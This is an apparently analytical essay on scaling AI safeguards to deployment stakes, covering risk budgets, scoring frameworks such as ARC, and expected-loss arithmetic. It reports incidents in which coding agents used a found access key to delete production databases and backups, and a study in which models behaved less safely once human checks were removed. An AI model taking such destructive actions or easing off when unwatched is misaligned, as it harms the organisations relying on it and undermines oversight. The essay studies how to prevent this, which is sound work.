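# Matching AI safeguards to the stakes: internal tools, customer-facing products, autonomous systems and safety-critical applications

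## The decision and the four kinds of deployment

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to text. One model can serve many purposes. A company might use it to search internal documents, so that employees can ask what the travel policy allows. A shop might put the same model behind the chat window on its website. An engineering team might let it change production servers, the machines that run a live service. A car supplier might use it to write software that helps a car brake. When the model makes a mistake in the document search, an employee loses a few minutes. A similar mistake in the shop's chat can produce a promise of a refund that the shop never offered. A mistake on the servers can erase the customer records, and a mistake in the braking software can kill someone.

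Anyone who deploys an AI model has to decide how tightly to constrain it: what it may read and change, which actions need a person's consent, who reviews the output, and how to repair the damage when these safeguards fail. Every constraint has drawbacks, so tighter is not always better. A document search that needs a manager's permission for each query, for example, would be impractical. The level of constraint should therefore depend on what can go wrong, but it is much less clear how much it should increase with the stakes, or when calculating the answer is worth the effort.

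Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposes on his website Delegation Risk that organisations set a maximum risk for the whole system, a *risk budget*, and divide it among the parts. He thinks this is of little use for low-stakes internal tools, becomes more useful for customer-facing products and then for autonomous systems, and is essential for safety-critical applications. We need to define a few terms before testing that claim.

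### Deployments, tool calls and agents

A *deployment* is an AI system in a particular use, with its data, permissions, users and surrounding checks. The four examples above are different deployments even if they all use the same model, because much of what determines the harm lies outside the model. For example, a chat model with no connection to the order database cannot corrupt it, whatever the model outputs.

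On its own, a language model produces only text. To change anything else, it needs tools. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the steps. The developer gives the model a list of available operations, such as querying a database or sending an email, and the input format for each. When the model's reply contains a request for one of them, ordinary software reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. This exchange is called a *tool call*. Because the model never runs the operation itself, other software can refuse the request or hold it for a person to approve before anything is carried out.

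If the exchange repeats until the model stops requesting tools, the result is an agent. Willison (2025) quotes a definition that Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave at a company conference, "Agents are models using tools in a loop". This is adequate for engineering, but for safety the tools matter more than the loop, since a model that only searches documents in a loop changes nothing outside itself. For the purpose of safeguards, an *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments.

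The car differs from the other examples because the model often does its work long before anyone drives. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a language model write adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the one ahead. Their software compiled each attempt, analysed it for faults, ran tests and sent errors back to the model for another try. Code that passed was then tested in a driving simulator. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) described a pilot in which nine developers at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO used a language-model coding assistant for two weeks on active production projects. AUMOVIO makes brake systems and the software that controls them, according to its *Brake System Roadmap*, but the developers used the assistant for their own everyday tasks, not brake code in particular.

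In both cases the car would run finished code that engineers could inspect first. Some carmakers have already put a model in the car itself. The Chinese manufacturer XPeng uses a vision-language-action model, which is related to language models and turns camera images into driving actions. No engineer can review each of those actions in advance. 于 (2026) reports in *小鹏加速高阶智驾出海，第二代VLA模型在德国通过本地化测试* that, according to XPeng, its cars in China cover 50.44% of their distance with driving assistance, after nearly half a year of the current version.

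### Three families of safeguard

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller or easier to undo. Computer security has long sorted safeguards by purpose. O'Reilly's *Understanding the Goals of Controls*, part of an exam guide for security staff, gives the usual division into controls that prevent losses, detect violations or reverse the impact. This division fits AI systems well enough.

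*Prevention* acts before harm occurs. Permissions limit which files an agent can open and which commands it can run. Isolation keeps the agent in a copy of the system, so its mistakes don't affect the live one, and an approval step holds a proposed action until a person approves it. Gooen's *Core Concepts*, from Delegation Risk, adds some less familiar limits, such as giving a component less information about the wider system, no memory between calls, or no channel to other components. These limits make it harder for a faulty or hostile component to plan and coordinate.

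The startup PocketOS seems to have had too few safeguards in April 2026. Smith (2026) recounts in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that a coding agent doing an ordinary job there found an access key in the code and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The key evidently gave the agent enough access to do this.

*Detection* finds the error as it happens or afterwards. Filters screen outputs, logs record actions, and staff or monitoring software watch for odd behaviour. A filter that also blocks what it finds belongs to both families. The value of detection depends on how much time it leaves to respond. Mallett (2026) also reports, in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, that the deletion took nine seconds, which is too short for someone reading a log to step in.

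A check can also measure the wrong thing. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored code with simple pattern-matching checkers. C code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped averaged 2.45 coding violations per function, compared with 1.22 to 1.80 for code from the models. The generated code was not necessarily safer. The models consistently added guards against bad inputs, which improved their scores, whereas engineers often leave out a guard because they know another part of the program already handles the problem. The researchers also let developers start the check themselves, because they considered a model badly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny.

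*Recovery* limits or repairs the damage through measures such as an undo function, a backup or an insurance policy. Insurance pays for a loss but doesn't restore what was lost, so it can complement a backup but not replace one. Backups can also fail. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. One advantage of recovery is that it works whatever caused the damage. When the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had to re-edit a whole season of a reality show and delay the premiere until 2027, the question arose whether AI had deleted it. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person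 or an AI had deleted it.

All of these take money for engineering time, storage and premiums, but money is often the smallest burden. They also add delay, which is harder to see in a budget. Each tool call adds at least one round trip, and Anthropic warns that for light tasks the overhead can exceed the work itself. The same applies to a check that runs as a separate call. In the AUMOVIO pilot, six of the eight developers who answered the question preferred the configuration that included the fastest models. Zinovyeva and colleagues infer that waiting time matters a good deal when someone is reading and editing in short cycles, though they note that speed was not the only difference between the options. In a car, delay can itself be a hazard. Extra defensive checks take up scarce memory and can lengthen the worst-case running time of code that must respond by a deadline.

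Safeguards also remove useful functions. Denying an agent write access keeps it from breaking the server but also from fixing it. In Delegation Risk's *FAQ & Common Objections*, Gooen says that his constraints deliberately limit what AI can do. Finally, safeguards take up human attention, which is probably the hardest resource to increase. Gooen holds that overseeing every action does not scale. At AUMOVIO, qualified engineers must still review everything the assistant produces, however much time it saves in writing code.

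### The ranking and what stands behind it

Gooen gives the ranking in two Delegation Risk documents. The FAQ includes a reason for each category, and the *5-Minute Introduction* includes a note on how thoroughly to apply the method.

| Kind of deployment | Value of risk budgeting | Gooen's reason | How thoroughly to apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes internal tools | Low | Simple safeguards are enough; mistakes are recoverable | Lightly |
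| Customer-facing products | Medium | Risk to reputation and of legal liability | With medium rigour |
| Autonomous systems | High | Limited human oversight of real-world actions | In full |
| Safety-critical applications | Essential | Regulation and possible catastrophe | Essential |

His example of a low-stakes tool is a Slack chatbot that answers staff questions from company documents. He puts its expected loss, the sum of each possible harm's probability times its damage, at $56 a month against a budget of $500, and concludes that it can go live. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes customer-facing chatbots that fill gaps in their information with invented answers that read like company policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that leave the business to pay. The PocketOS deletion shows why oversight matters for autonomous systems, since no person checked the agent's action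 before it reached the database. Failures in safety-critical systems can kill people, and a regulator may demand evidence of safety even if the manufacturer doesn't think it worth producing.

The categories overlap, however, because they sort deployments by different criteria: who uses the system, whether it acts unsupervised, and what it can damage. The PocketOS agent was an internal tool in that staff used it and customers did not, so a company that sorted by audience alone would have put it in the lowest category. XPeng's driving system belongs to the top three at once. The sensible reading puts each deployment in the highest category that fits it. Even so, the first row depends heavily on whether a deployment is "low-stakes", and the ranking does not explain how to tell.

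Gooen also makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that constraints should be tighter where the risk is greater, so a public question-answering bot needs less constraint than a system that deploys code. The second is that budgeting risk with numbers is more useful where the risk is greater. The first is close to common sense, but the second could be false even where the first is true. For example, one tight constraint is a rule that no agent may hold a key that can delete both the production data and the backups. This rule would probably have saved PocketOS, and nobody needs to estimate a probability to adopt it.

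Gooen acknowledges that little evidence supports the method. According to Delegation Risk's *About This Site*, he produced roughly 100,000 words in a few days with substantial help from Claude. Domain experts have not reviewed most of it in depth, and some specific claims may be wrong. The formulas and numbers are illustrative, all but one of the case studies are hypothetical, and nobody has validated the practical advice in a production system. The FAQ states that there is no proof the method works for AI systems specifically.

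The ranking therefore has no authority of its own, but it deserves a test, mainly because the underlying method is much older than the website. Nuclear engineers set a target for a whole plant and divide it among components, and financial firms do something similar with losses. In Delegation Risk's *Introduction*, Gooen calls the nuclear record impressive and the financial one more mixed, and he allows that for AI the overhead might outweigh the benefits, a claim that can be tested against evidence. There is also demand for a rule of this kind. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count gives no failure rate without the number of agents in use, but it does show that PocketOS was not an isolated case.

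### Proportionality and its two errors

The ranking rests on an older principle, *proportionality*, which means that the burden of safeguards should match the harm they prevent. The consultancy BCG's *AI risk management needs a better model* argues for much the same thing, by analogy with electricity companies, which give most of their attention to the most serious and widespread outages. Singapore's government took a similar approach in its January 2026 guidance on agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the guidance's four parts, the first of which is to assess and bound the risks upfront. These examples suggest that people unfamiliar with Gooen's site also want to match effort to risk, but they are not evidence that numerical budgets work.

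Proportionality guards against constraining an agent too little or too much. Too little constraint leaves the agent with powers its task does not need, and the organisation finds out only after they have caused harm. Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) mentions unauthorised payments and leaks of sensitive data as the fears behind the guidance, which advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. Too much constraint wastes money and time, and can make a useful system useless. The Singaporean authorities considered this risk too, and say their approach leaves room for innovation. Gooen advises estimators to lean towards overstating risk, which seems right for a brake, but for a document search it would add checks that cost more than the mistakes they catch.

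Having too few safeguards is easier to notice than having too many. A wiped database makes the news, but nobody files an incident report when a review committee blocks a tool or staff give up on one because it is too slow. An organisation that learns only from incidents will therefore tend to tighten safeguards on everything, including its document search. The people who review the search tool's answers then have less time to review the agent with access to the servers.

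## What makes the stakes of a deployment high or low

To use the ranking, an organisation first has to judge a deployment's *stakes*, meaning how much harm it could do. The stakes depend on how severe the harm is, how far one failure reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and how often the system acts. They also depend on how sensitive the data is and on the position of the people who would be harmed.

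### The components

*Severity* is how bad one instance of the harm is. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether agents notice risk, and separates what an action does from the circumstances around it. It calls severity "harm intensity" and illustrates it by comparing a message containing a scheduling error with one containing leaked passwords, and a $500 transfer with a $500,000 one.

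Comparing different kinds of harm is harder. The five-level scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts 1 to 99 casualties on the same level as a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million or a privacy breach affecting up to a million people. A hospital and a bank might reasonably disagree with that. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that no exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar is defensible, because any such rate is a value judgement disguised as a number. The warning is fair, but an organisation with limited money still has to choose between protecting records and protecting cash, so it applies some exchange rate whether or not it writes one down.

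*Reach*, which engineers often call blast radius, is how many people, systems or records one failure can affect. Shang and colleagues keep separate counts of the things an action touches directly and the things that depend on them. For example, an edit to a company-wide email template touches one file but changes the messages of every team that uses it. Permissions that an agent never uses also count. Nagaraj and Lee compare them to credit lines that a bank's customers have not yet drawn on, which look harmless until a crisis. An attacker who controls the agent can use all of its permissions, including those it never used.

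*Reversibility* is whether someone can put things back as they were. An action that is technically reversible may not be reversible in practice. For example, someone can delete a public post, but the people who read it still have the information. Irreversible harm is not always severe. Permanently deleting cache files is irreversible but hardly matters, because software can usually rebuild them.

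Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish an action's reversibility from whether a person must approve it. Reversibility depends on how the tool works and how hard the action would be to roll back, while the approval requirement is part of the design around the action. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it. To make an action more reversible, the designer has to change the action itself, for instance by having the agent write a draft that takes effect only after a separate step.

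People can still disagree about which actions are reversible. Safin and Balta describe an agent that emails incoming documents to the responsible office. They class this as reversible because the staff who receive a misdirected document can correct the mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both seem right, because one email goes to staff and the other to a customer. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) accounts for such differences by assigning a risk level to each call together with its inputs, rather than to the tool. A bulk delete with no filter is riskier than one with a narrow filter, though both use the same tool.

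*Frequency* is how often the system acts. If each step has a probability *h* of a harmful action, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Nagaraj and Lee simulate an agent that handles customers' requests in sessions of 12 steps, with a 0.4% chance of a harmful financial action at each step under normal conditions. That gives 4.7% per session, and 9.2% if the session is twice as long. (They describe the growth as faster than proportional, but their formula gives slightly less than double.)

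Shang and colleagues group the sensitivity of data, the vulnerability of people and differences in power into one component, *target susceptibility*. Health records are more sensitive than operational logs, and a child is less able to spot bad advice than an adult who knows the technology.

Organisations should probably also consider whether the people exposed to a risk have consented to it. An employee who volunteers to try a coding assistant can stop using it, whereas a pedestrian never agreed to the software in an approaching car. Consent does not make an injury less severe, but it affects who is entitled to accept the risk, so a company has more freedom to risk its own time than a stranger's safety.

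### Stakes, probability, capability and autonomy

The stakes of a deployment depend on how much harm a failure would cause, not on how likely failure is. Braking software may fail extremely rarely, but a failure can kill someone. In a formula Nagaraj and Lee adapted from bank lending, expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius, and only the last two factors describe the stakes.

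The factors can still be correlated. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, and may also hide the evidence and widen the agent's access. In the simulation, multiplying the factors' averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. The inputs are illustrative, so the size of the gap means little, but anyone who estimates the factors separately and multiplies them will tend to underestimate the loss.

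Safin and Balta treat model capability as its own design choice, noting that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes with its tools and so may need less supervision. This makes failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm a given failure would do. Capability can still affect the stakes, because a stronger model may find uses for its permissions that a weaker one would miss.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human involvement. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that it comes from how developers configure an agent, not from the tools they give it. Anthropic's ratings of real agent activity, on scales from 1 to 10, show that a more autonomous task can be less risky. Routine system health monitoring averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4.

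IMDA, the government body behind Singapore's guidance on agents, lists autonomy alongside the scope and reversibility of actions as a factor in *risk*, which depends on the probability of harm as well as the stakes. A human check makes a bad action less likely to take effect. When Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios to remove the check before an action, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had behaved safely became unsafe. Part of this change probably occurred because there was no longer a confirmation prompt to stop rash actions before they did harm. The result still suggests that models do not reliably become more careful when nobody is checking.

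### Scoring a deployment with ARC

Several groups have tried to turn these components into a score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and then assigns it to a low, medium or high tier. One of its examples is a decision-support system, such as a tool that advises doctors or financial staff.

| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Decision support |
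|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person in the loop for every action | No real-time oversight | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full power to execute transactions | 1 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
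| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Inferences across sessions | 2 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 1 |

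The scores total 17 and average 1.42. A single 2, or an average of at least 1.5, moves a system from the low tier to the medium tier, and any 3, or full autonomy, puts it in the high tier. The decision-support system is in the high tier solely because of its data. Controls for that tier include third-party validation and continuous monitoring, and the board may have to approve the deployment.

An average alone would have hidden that score of 3. One 3 and eleven 1s average 1.17, the same average that Liu and colleagues give a chatbot for internal documents. A system could even score 3 for both reversibility and blast radius and, with 1s elsewhere, average only 1.33. Physical agents, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, also average lower (1.92) than software agents that call outside services (2.08). This may be partly because ARC has no dimension for physical injury.

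Liu and colleagues use the average score to separate the low tier from the medium tier, but under their rules it has no effect. The average cannot reach 1.5 unless at least one score is above 1, and any score above 1 already rules out the low tier. In practice, the tier depends on the highest score and the autonomy level.

Blending several factors into one score can hide a high potential impact. A rival formula in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) multiplies an agent's potential impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5), takes 60% of the result, and adds 40% of a score for its tools. The tool score is sensibly capped at 20, so that dozens of harmless read-only tools cannot make an agent look dangerous. But an agent with the maximum impact whose every action needs approval (autonomy 1) scores at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest tier.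 An agent that makes large wire transfers would thus get the lightest testing as long as someone approves each one. The approval requirement lowers the score even if nobody has shown that the reviewer catches mistakes.

ARC's worst-score rule avoids this but has the opposite fault of rating too few systems as low-risk. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are high-risk, three are medium and none is low. The chatbot for internal documents is medium because it remembers the conversation and can read internal files, and the controls for that tier include a kill switch. Because ARC rates even this chatbot as medium-risk, it is little help in deciding where light safeguards are enough.

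The rule also depends on every score being right. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, but score their action authority as 1, which means read-only or advisory. Their rubric assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, and that score would move transaction agents from medium to high. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

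Both approaches score components separately, although the importance of each depends on the others. Wide reach, for example, is a concern only if the harm is more than trivial. It is probably better to list the worst plausible incidents, judge each one as a whole, and base the stakes level on the most serious. Permanently deleting cache files would then be rated as minor, and averaging could not hide the severity of a single leak of health records.

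### Where the four categories mislead

The same exercise shows the weakness of Gooen's four categories. An internal tool that ranks job applicants can harm people outside the organization, who did not choose it and may never learn why they were rejected. A bias in the ranking can affect every applicant, and the EU's AI Act classifies such tools as high-risk. Yet sorting by audience groups this tool with the document search, because only recruiters use it.

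An internal coding agent can be low or high stakes. In ARC's separate guide for coding assistants, the expected tier is low for a tool that only suggests code and high for an agent connected to production systems. The same engineers may use both, but the agent's access raises the stakes, as the PocketOS deletion illustrated.

The customer-facing category overstates the stakes of a public museum guide. ARC gives anything public-facing a 3 for blast radius, which puts the guide in the same tier as a surgical robot. Yet its worst likely error is giving thousands of visitors the wrong date for a painting. The stakes would rise if it also answered questions about allergens in the café.

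A translation aid in a hospital can be high-stakes even though it is a simple internal tool that a nurse uses and that only produces text. If it drops a "not" from an answer about allergies, the patient may receive a drug that kills them. The patient is unlikely to catch the error, because someone who could check the translation would hardly need it. ARC would probably rate this tool high, but because of its access to health records rather than the danger of a mistranslation. If the hospital removed the personal details, the data score would fall while the danger to the patient stayed the same.

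The hardest case may be a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) used inside the company that built it. The users are experts and no customers are involved, but if the model helps write the company's products or train its successors, an error can spread to systems that many other people rely on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends checking for failures that cascade across connected systems even when the immediate use does not seem high-stakes.

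People may also supervise such a model less as it improves. Between August and December 2025, human interventions in Anthropic's internal sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, but this also gives them fewer chances to notice a serious one.

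The categories are useful as a first guess, but putting each deployment in the highest category that fits already requires assessing the stakes. A hospital, for example, will recognise its translation aid as safety-critical only after working out what harm a wrong translation could cause.

### Small harms and shared models

Harms also add up across a deployment. Suppose the document search gives a bad answer to one query in a hundred, and each bad answer wastes five minutes. At 10,000 queries a day, staff lose more than eight hours of work daily. That loss is steady, so the company can compare it with the price of a better search tool.

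Rare but severe harms are harder to tolerate. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an irreversible transfer still gets past human review in about 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that means about 660 such transfers, with a median size of $80,000, before counting any added harm from attacks. At the same volume, a limit of one per thousand sessions would permit 1,000 such transfers a year.

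Deployments that share a model can also fail at the same time. Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much money an organisation would need per agent to cover its recoverable losses in 99 cases out of 100. For a single agent, the requirement is $2,245. With 256 agents that fail independently, it falls to $153 each, because bad months for some coincide with good months for others. If all 256 share one model, the requirement is $782 each, or about $200,000 in total instead of $39,000. The fivefold difference depends on how strongly the simulation correlates the agents' failures, but any such correlation reduces the benefit of having many agents.

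A company with thirty low-stakes tools on one model should therefore also consider what happens if all thirty go wrong at once. It doesn't need a separate model for each tool, because a shared model is simpler to test and one correction can repair every tool. But staff need some way to work without the model.

When agents rely on one another, one agent's failure can affect the others. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a financial firm with 17 agents, in which the agent that directs trades failed its safety test. Their rule suspended the six agents that relied on that agent's output, directly or through others, including a report formatter. A data-lookup agent that seems trivial on its own also has higher stakes if a trading agent acts on what it returns.

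### How common high-stakes actions are

Most of what agents do appears to be low-stakes. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. Claude read each call in context, rated its risk and autonomy, and judged whether the action was reversible, whether the agent had safeguards and whether a person was involved. It labelled only 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000 calls, irreversible. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

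These figures cover one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude assigned the labels. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading customers' data. The researchers found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so the true share is probably below 73%. But a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real use.

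The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not of deployments. An agent that edits 200 files and then irreversibly changes a live database adds 200 reversible calls and one irreversible call to the count, although the deployment as a whole can do permanent damage. Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation, so it could have missed a harmful sequence of innocent-looking steps.

Stein's study, which does not depend on a single AI provider, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. It estimated their use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called them. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. Stein rated the tools' stakes by how consequential decisions are in the occupations they support. This is a rough proxy that would miss much of the difference between a translator in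 a museum and one in a hospital. Most of the action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast, and some of those payments cannot be reversed.

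## Risk budgets and how they are calculated

After judging how much harm a deployment could do, an organisation has to decide how much it will accept. A risk budget is that limit expressed as a number, either a maximum expected loss or a maximum failure rate. With a budget of $2,000 a month, a company could launch a system with an expected monthly loss of $1,500. If the expected loss were $3,000, it would first have to remove a permission, add a check or drop a feature.

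Risk appetite is vaguer than a risk budget. A bank may say it is cautious with customers' money, but nobody can test a chatbot against that description until the bank turns it into a limit. Investment firms use risk budgets to set such limits. Altss' *Risk Budget* (2025), an investor glossary entry, calls the result "enforceable sizing", meaning limits on how much risk each investment may add to the portfolio.

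A risk budget of $2,000 a month is a limit on the average loss the system is expected to cause. The company doesn't set that money aside, and the figure doesn't determine how much it should spend on safeguards. In most months the system may cause no loss, and in a bad month it could cause a hundred times the budget.

A risk budget most closely resembles the *error budget* that software engineers use to run online services. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, a sample policy from Google, defines an error budget as 1 minus the reliability target. A service with a target of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks may therefore fail 1,000 of them. The same target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in 30 days (43,200 minutes). If the service exceeds its budget, the team stops releasing changes, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service meets its target again.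 Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Understanding error budget overspend*, compare the error budget to a household budget, which it is fine to spend. A team that is within its budget can use what remains to release features faster and accept a few more outages.

This works because failed requests are common enough to count and mostly do similar damage. The worst AI failures are rare, and the damage they do varies. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of causing a serious breach, the company will probably see nothing for years, so it has to estimate how much of the budget the system uses. Using up whatever budget remains also makes little sense if the harm would fall on someone else.

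### The research assistant

Most risk budgets for AI limit expected loss. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring an AI system's risk while it runs, writes expected loss as *R* = Σ *L*(ω)*p*(ω), where ω is a possible outcome, *L*(ω) is the harm it does and *p*(ω) is its probability. Gooen's website, the Delegation Risk Framework, applies the same formula to an imaginary research assistant with three parts: a summariser that reads papers, a code deployer that puts software into production, and a coordinator that assigns tasks to both.

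| Part | Failure | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
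| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |
| Total | | | | $1,770 |

The organisation's budget is $2,000 a month, so the assistant passes with $230 to spare. The code deployer uses 55% of the budget, the coordinator 26% and the summariser 7.5%.

The table gives no period for the probabilities, but they must be monthly, since Gooen compares the total with a monthly budget. If they applied to each task and the assistant did 100 tasks a month, the expected monthly loss would be $177,000. Some of the probabilities look optimistic as monthly figures. A 5% chance of buggy code means an average of one bad deployment every 20 months, which would be a good record for a human team. Elsewhere on the site, Delegation Risk suggests a default probability of 0.1 for errors in a language model's output. Using that default for buggy code alone would raise the total to $2,770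 and put the assistant over budget. The total also leaves out any failure that nobody thought to list.

How the organisation divides the budget can also affect whether the assistant passes. Banerjee and Raju give separate limits to a system's data, hardware and model, and point out that one part can exceed its limit while the total stays acceptable because other parts use less than theirs. If the research assistant's three parts each had a third of the $2,000, the code deployer would be well over its share. Equal shares would be arbitrary, because deploying code is the most dangerous of the three jobs. But if a different team runs each part, separate limits let each team make changes without checking how much the others have used.

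### What the verifier buys

Gooen then adds a verifier that checks code before it reaches production. The verifier is ordinary software, not an AI model, and engineers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification. It stops 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts their probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and their expected loss from $100 to $1. The *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is therefore $1,671 a month. The site gives $671, apparently because the new sum omits the $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier does not prevent.

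So the verifier saves $99 a month. Software with a mathematical proof of correctness almost certainly costs more than that to build and maintain. Ordinary tests that caught half of the buggy deployments would save $500. Judged by expected loss, the verifier is a poor purchase and the company should pay for better tests first.

Expected loss, however, is the same for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as for a certain loss of $100. A company with $500,000 in the bank can easily afford to lose $100 every month, but losing $1 million would bankrupt it. The Delegation Risk Framework's *The Insurer's Dilemma*, a story about an insurer negotiating with a client, includes a similar pair of cases. Both have an expected loss of $50,000, but the client could lose at most $100,000 in one and $10 million in the other.

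Financial firms measure this with *expected shortfall*, which the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* defines as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. If no month contains more than one of the assistant's failures, the verifier reduces the average loss from about $73,000 to $63,000 in the worst 1% of months, and from $1 million to about $109,000 in the worst 0.01%. How effective the verifier appears therefore depends on how rare a disaster the company wants to survive.

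The probability is also doubtful. If the verifier cost $2,000 a month, it would pay for itself only if the chance of a malicious deployment were above about 1 in 500 a month, twenty times Gooen's figure. A company could hardly tell the two rates apart from its own records, because it would need about 125 years without an incident to rule out 1 in 500 with 95% confidence.

Some probabilities are even harder to estimate. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, from the reinsurer Gen Re, discusses an attack that hides a backdoor in the code an AI tool recommends. It argues that no insurer has a record of such an event, so an insurer can state only the most it could lose. With 4,000 policies that each pay up to $2 million, the maximum loss is $8 billion. The owner of the research assistant likewise cannot learn the probability of malicious code, but it can reduce its maximum loss, for example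 by keeping customer data out of the deployer's reach.

The verifier is therefore a poor purchase only for a company that could absorb a $1 million loss and has good reason to believe the 1 in 10,000 estimate. I expect few companies have such a reason.

### Two published scales

An organisation also has to choose the size of the budget, and two published scales suggest figures. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Reference* gives annual limits in dollars. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a paper on AI failures that monitoring misses, gives limits on the number of failures per 1,000 requests.

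| Kind of use | Gooen: expected loss per year | Bajaj: weighted failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | No figure | 100 |
| Internal tools | $50,000–100,000 | 20 |
| Customer-facing products | $10,000–50,000 | 5 |
| Financial systems | $1,000–10,000 | 1 (credit decisions) |
| Safety-critical systems | $100–1,000 | 1 (medical triage) |
| Potential for catastrophe | $0–100 | No figure |

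Gooen's figures limit a loss that the company estimates in advance. Bajaj's limit failures that have already happened, with weights of 3 for a critical failure, 2 for high severity, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. Suppose a credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one of high severity. That makes 5 weighted failures, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. (Bajaj prints 50% and a warning for this example, but the paper's own formula gives 5% and a healthy status.)

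At the same volume, the full budget would allow 33 critical failures a month. That seems high for credit decisions and far too high for medical triage, which Bajaj puts in the same class. The problem is the narrow range of the weights. One critical failure counts as much as six minor ones, whereas the largest damage in Gooen's research assistant is 500 times the smallest. The count also misses failures that nobody notices. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 19 set off no alert, and people found them only through audits, manual reviews or complaints.

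Nobody has validated either scale against real deployments. Bajaj describes the strictest limit as consistent with European AI law, international banking rules and British consumer protection, but doesn't derive it from them. Bajaj also offers no data for the limits of 5, 20 and 100.

Gooen's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. The research assistant's budget comes to $24,000 a year and the Slack chatbot's to $6,000, although an internal tool's budget would be at least $50,000 on the scale. An internal tool with an expected loss of $70,000 a year would be within its budget, yet high-risk by the definition in the site's glossary. Bajaj's categories list research assistants as experimental, with the loosest limit of all, but Gooen's research assistant can put code into production.

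### Counting severity twice

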